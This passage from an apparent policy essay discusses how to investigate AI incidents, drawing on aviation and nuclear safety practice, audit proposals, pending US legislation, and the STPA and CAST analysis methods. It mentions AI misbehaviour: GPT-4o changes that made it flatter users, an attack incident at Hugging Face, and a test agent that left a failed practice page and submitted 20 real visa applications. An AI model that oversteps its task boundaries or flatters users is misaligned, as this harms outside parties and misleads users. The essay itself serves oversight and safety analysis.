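Investigators can rerun an AI model more easily than they can recreate a plane crash, but findings about the model may not stay useful for as long. Thousands of similar aircraft may still be flying when a crash report comes out two years later, while an AI developer may have replaced its model in that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it.

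Investigators of AI incidents should look for causes that could outlast the model involved. A finding that one model misread one instruction may be useless once that model is gone. But if the company rewarded the wrong behaviour in training, or let staff resume tests without finding out why an alert had sounded, its next model could have the same problem. DOE's definition of a root cause is therefore especially useful for AI, because it requires that correcting the cause prevent similar failures.

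Corrective actions are also harder to test in AI. Adding a strainer to a pump affects only that pump, whereas retraining a model changes numbers it uses for many tasks. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked helpful, but together they may have made the model flatter its users.

Suppose retraining reduces the share of runs in which a model oversteps its task from 20% to 2%. About 50 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the improvement. If the retraining also doubled the rate of some other fault from 1% to 2%, the developer would first have to think of testing for that fault, and would then need about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. A narrower fix, such as removing the agent's access to live websites, is easier to check and less likely to have hidden effects on the model.

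### Who should investigate?

The main argument for an AI body like the NTSB is that companies should not decide what investigators see. OpenAI, for example, excluded the training behind the Hugging Face attack from the outside inquiry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out in an article in The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also protect their intellectual property. A permanent body could also compare incidents at different companies and start work before evidence disappeared. American railroads learned more from one another's accidents than from their own, which supports comparing incidents across companies.

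But independence would not ensure that anyone followed the investigator's advice. The NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment showing pilots the traffic around them, but the FAA has not required it. After the collision near Reagan airport, a bill to require it passed the Senate unanimously but failed in the House by one vote. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reports that the two chambers have since agreed in principle on a requirement. An investigator of AI incidents would also need a regulator willing to act on its findings.

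Brundage and colleagues propose instead that private auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security. Companies already have the experts and the data, so they can start an inquiry at once. The auditors would review the whole organisation, including its decisions about safety, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. They would see confidential material under strict conditions, then publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

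The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, which depends heavily on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant company deception, but Brundage and colleagues accept that nobody can do this yet. They also recognise that a company that pays its auditor may choose a lenient one, so they want rules against shopping for auditors, other ways of paying them, and a separate body to oversee them.

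Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, has suggested a similar approach, in which auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the power to check and enforce, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This would protect trade secrets, but other developers could miss lessons reported only to one company's board, just as nuclear operators missed the lesson of the first incident at Davis-Besse.

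Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a report describing an unfixed weakness could help attackers. But that risk is a better reason to delay or edit a report, as American aviation investigators do with cockpit recordings, than to keep investigators out.

Cost is a more serious objection to investigating every incident. The researchers at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits on a narrow inquiry, and a public body would have to compete with AI companies for skilled staff. A compromise modelled on the nuclear industry would have companies investigate most events themselves and an outside body check their work. Independent investigators would take over the few cases that are most serious or that other companies are most likely to learn from.

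### The power to insist

The White House task force has said that reporting incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement specified no penalties or way of monitoring compliance. A week later, the task force warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The recommendations are therefore due in February 2027.

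Other proposals in Congress include the FRONTIER Act, co-sponsored by Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reporting of incidents and containment failures. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require the NSA to review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such a review could prevent some incidents, but it would come too late for those that happen during testing, as the one at Hugging Face did.

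Emil Michael, another vice chair of the task force, has the opposite concern. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes his warning that Congress could write a regulation that would "kill the industry". Rules that require a full investigation of every odd response could overwhelm companies and regulators, but a duty to preserve evidence and report loss of control would be much less of a burden.

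Even a strict duty to report would be weaker than Criterion XVI, which also requires a nuclear operator to find and correct the cause and lets the NRC reject its analysis. The federal AI guidance asks companies to strengthen their controls and check that they work before restarting agents, but it leaves the decision to restart to the company's senior leaders. They could approve a fix as weak as a hospital's reminder to staff, such as a new line in the agent's instructions, without needing anyone outside the company to agree that it was enough.

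### Old lessons and a newer method

Kroll and colleagues argue that people working on responsible AI have ignored many of the lessons from older disasters. They say the field treats AI as an entirely new technology and concentrates on improving models and test scores, although safety also depends on deadlines, incentives and whether managers want to hear bad news.

One example is software that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Black patients' care had cost less than that of white patients with the same conditions, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs, and more accurate predictions of cost would not have helped. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, but did not see that their measure of illness concealed it.

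The argument is persuasive about organisations, and the missed warnings at OpenAI fit it well. It is less complete as a guide to investigating AI, because Kroll and colleagues say little about what to do when retraining changes the system under investigation. They also count model-focused audits among the rituals people adopt without checking whether they reduce risk. Brundage and colleagues partly answer this by auditing the whole company, but they too would need to show that audits prevent incidents.

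Leveson's methods offer a practical way to include the organisation in the analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA, her method for finding hazards in advance, to an AI company's internal use of an agent. Mylius found that leading developers' safety frameworks described workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He argues that STPA can find causes that such methods miss, including interactions that analysts overlook when they examine each component separately.

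The work involved need not be prohibitive. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This estimate is encouraging, but it was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of online services, not AI agents.

CAST, the accident investigation method based on the same theory, could reuse the control structure a company had already drawn for STPA. In the visa case, the safety constraint would be that an agent in a test must not act on real organisations. The controllers would include the agent, the staff who designed the test and the managers who decided what the agent could access. The agent acted unsafely by submitting the live form, but an analyst would also ask what the staff should have done when the practice form failed, and how they would have known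 about the failure.

One application was submitted in May and the other 19 in August, so an analyst would also ask whether anyone could have noticed the first in time to prevent the rest. Stopping the test whenever a practice page fails to load would address this fault. Regularly checking which outside websites the agents had contacted would also catch cases where the practice page worked but the agent left it anyway.
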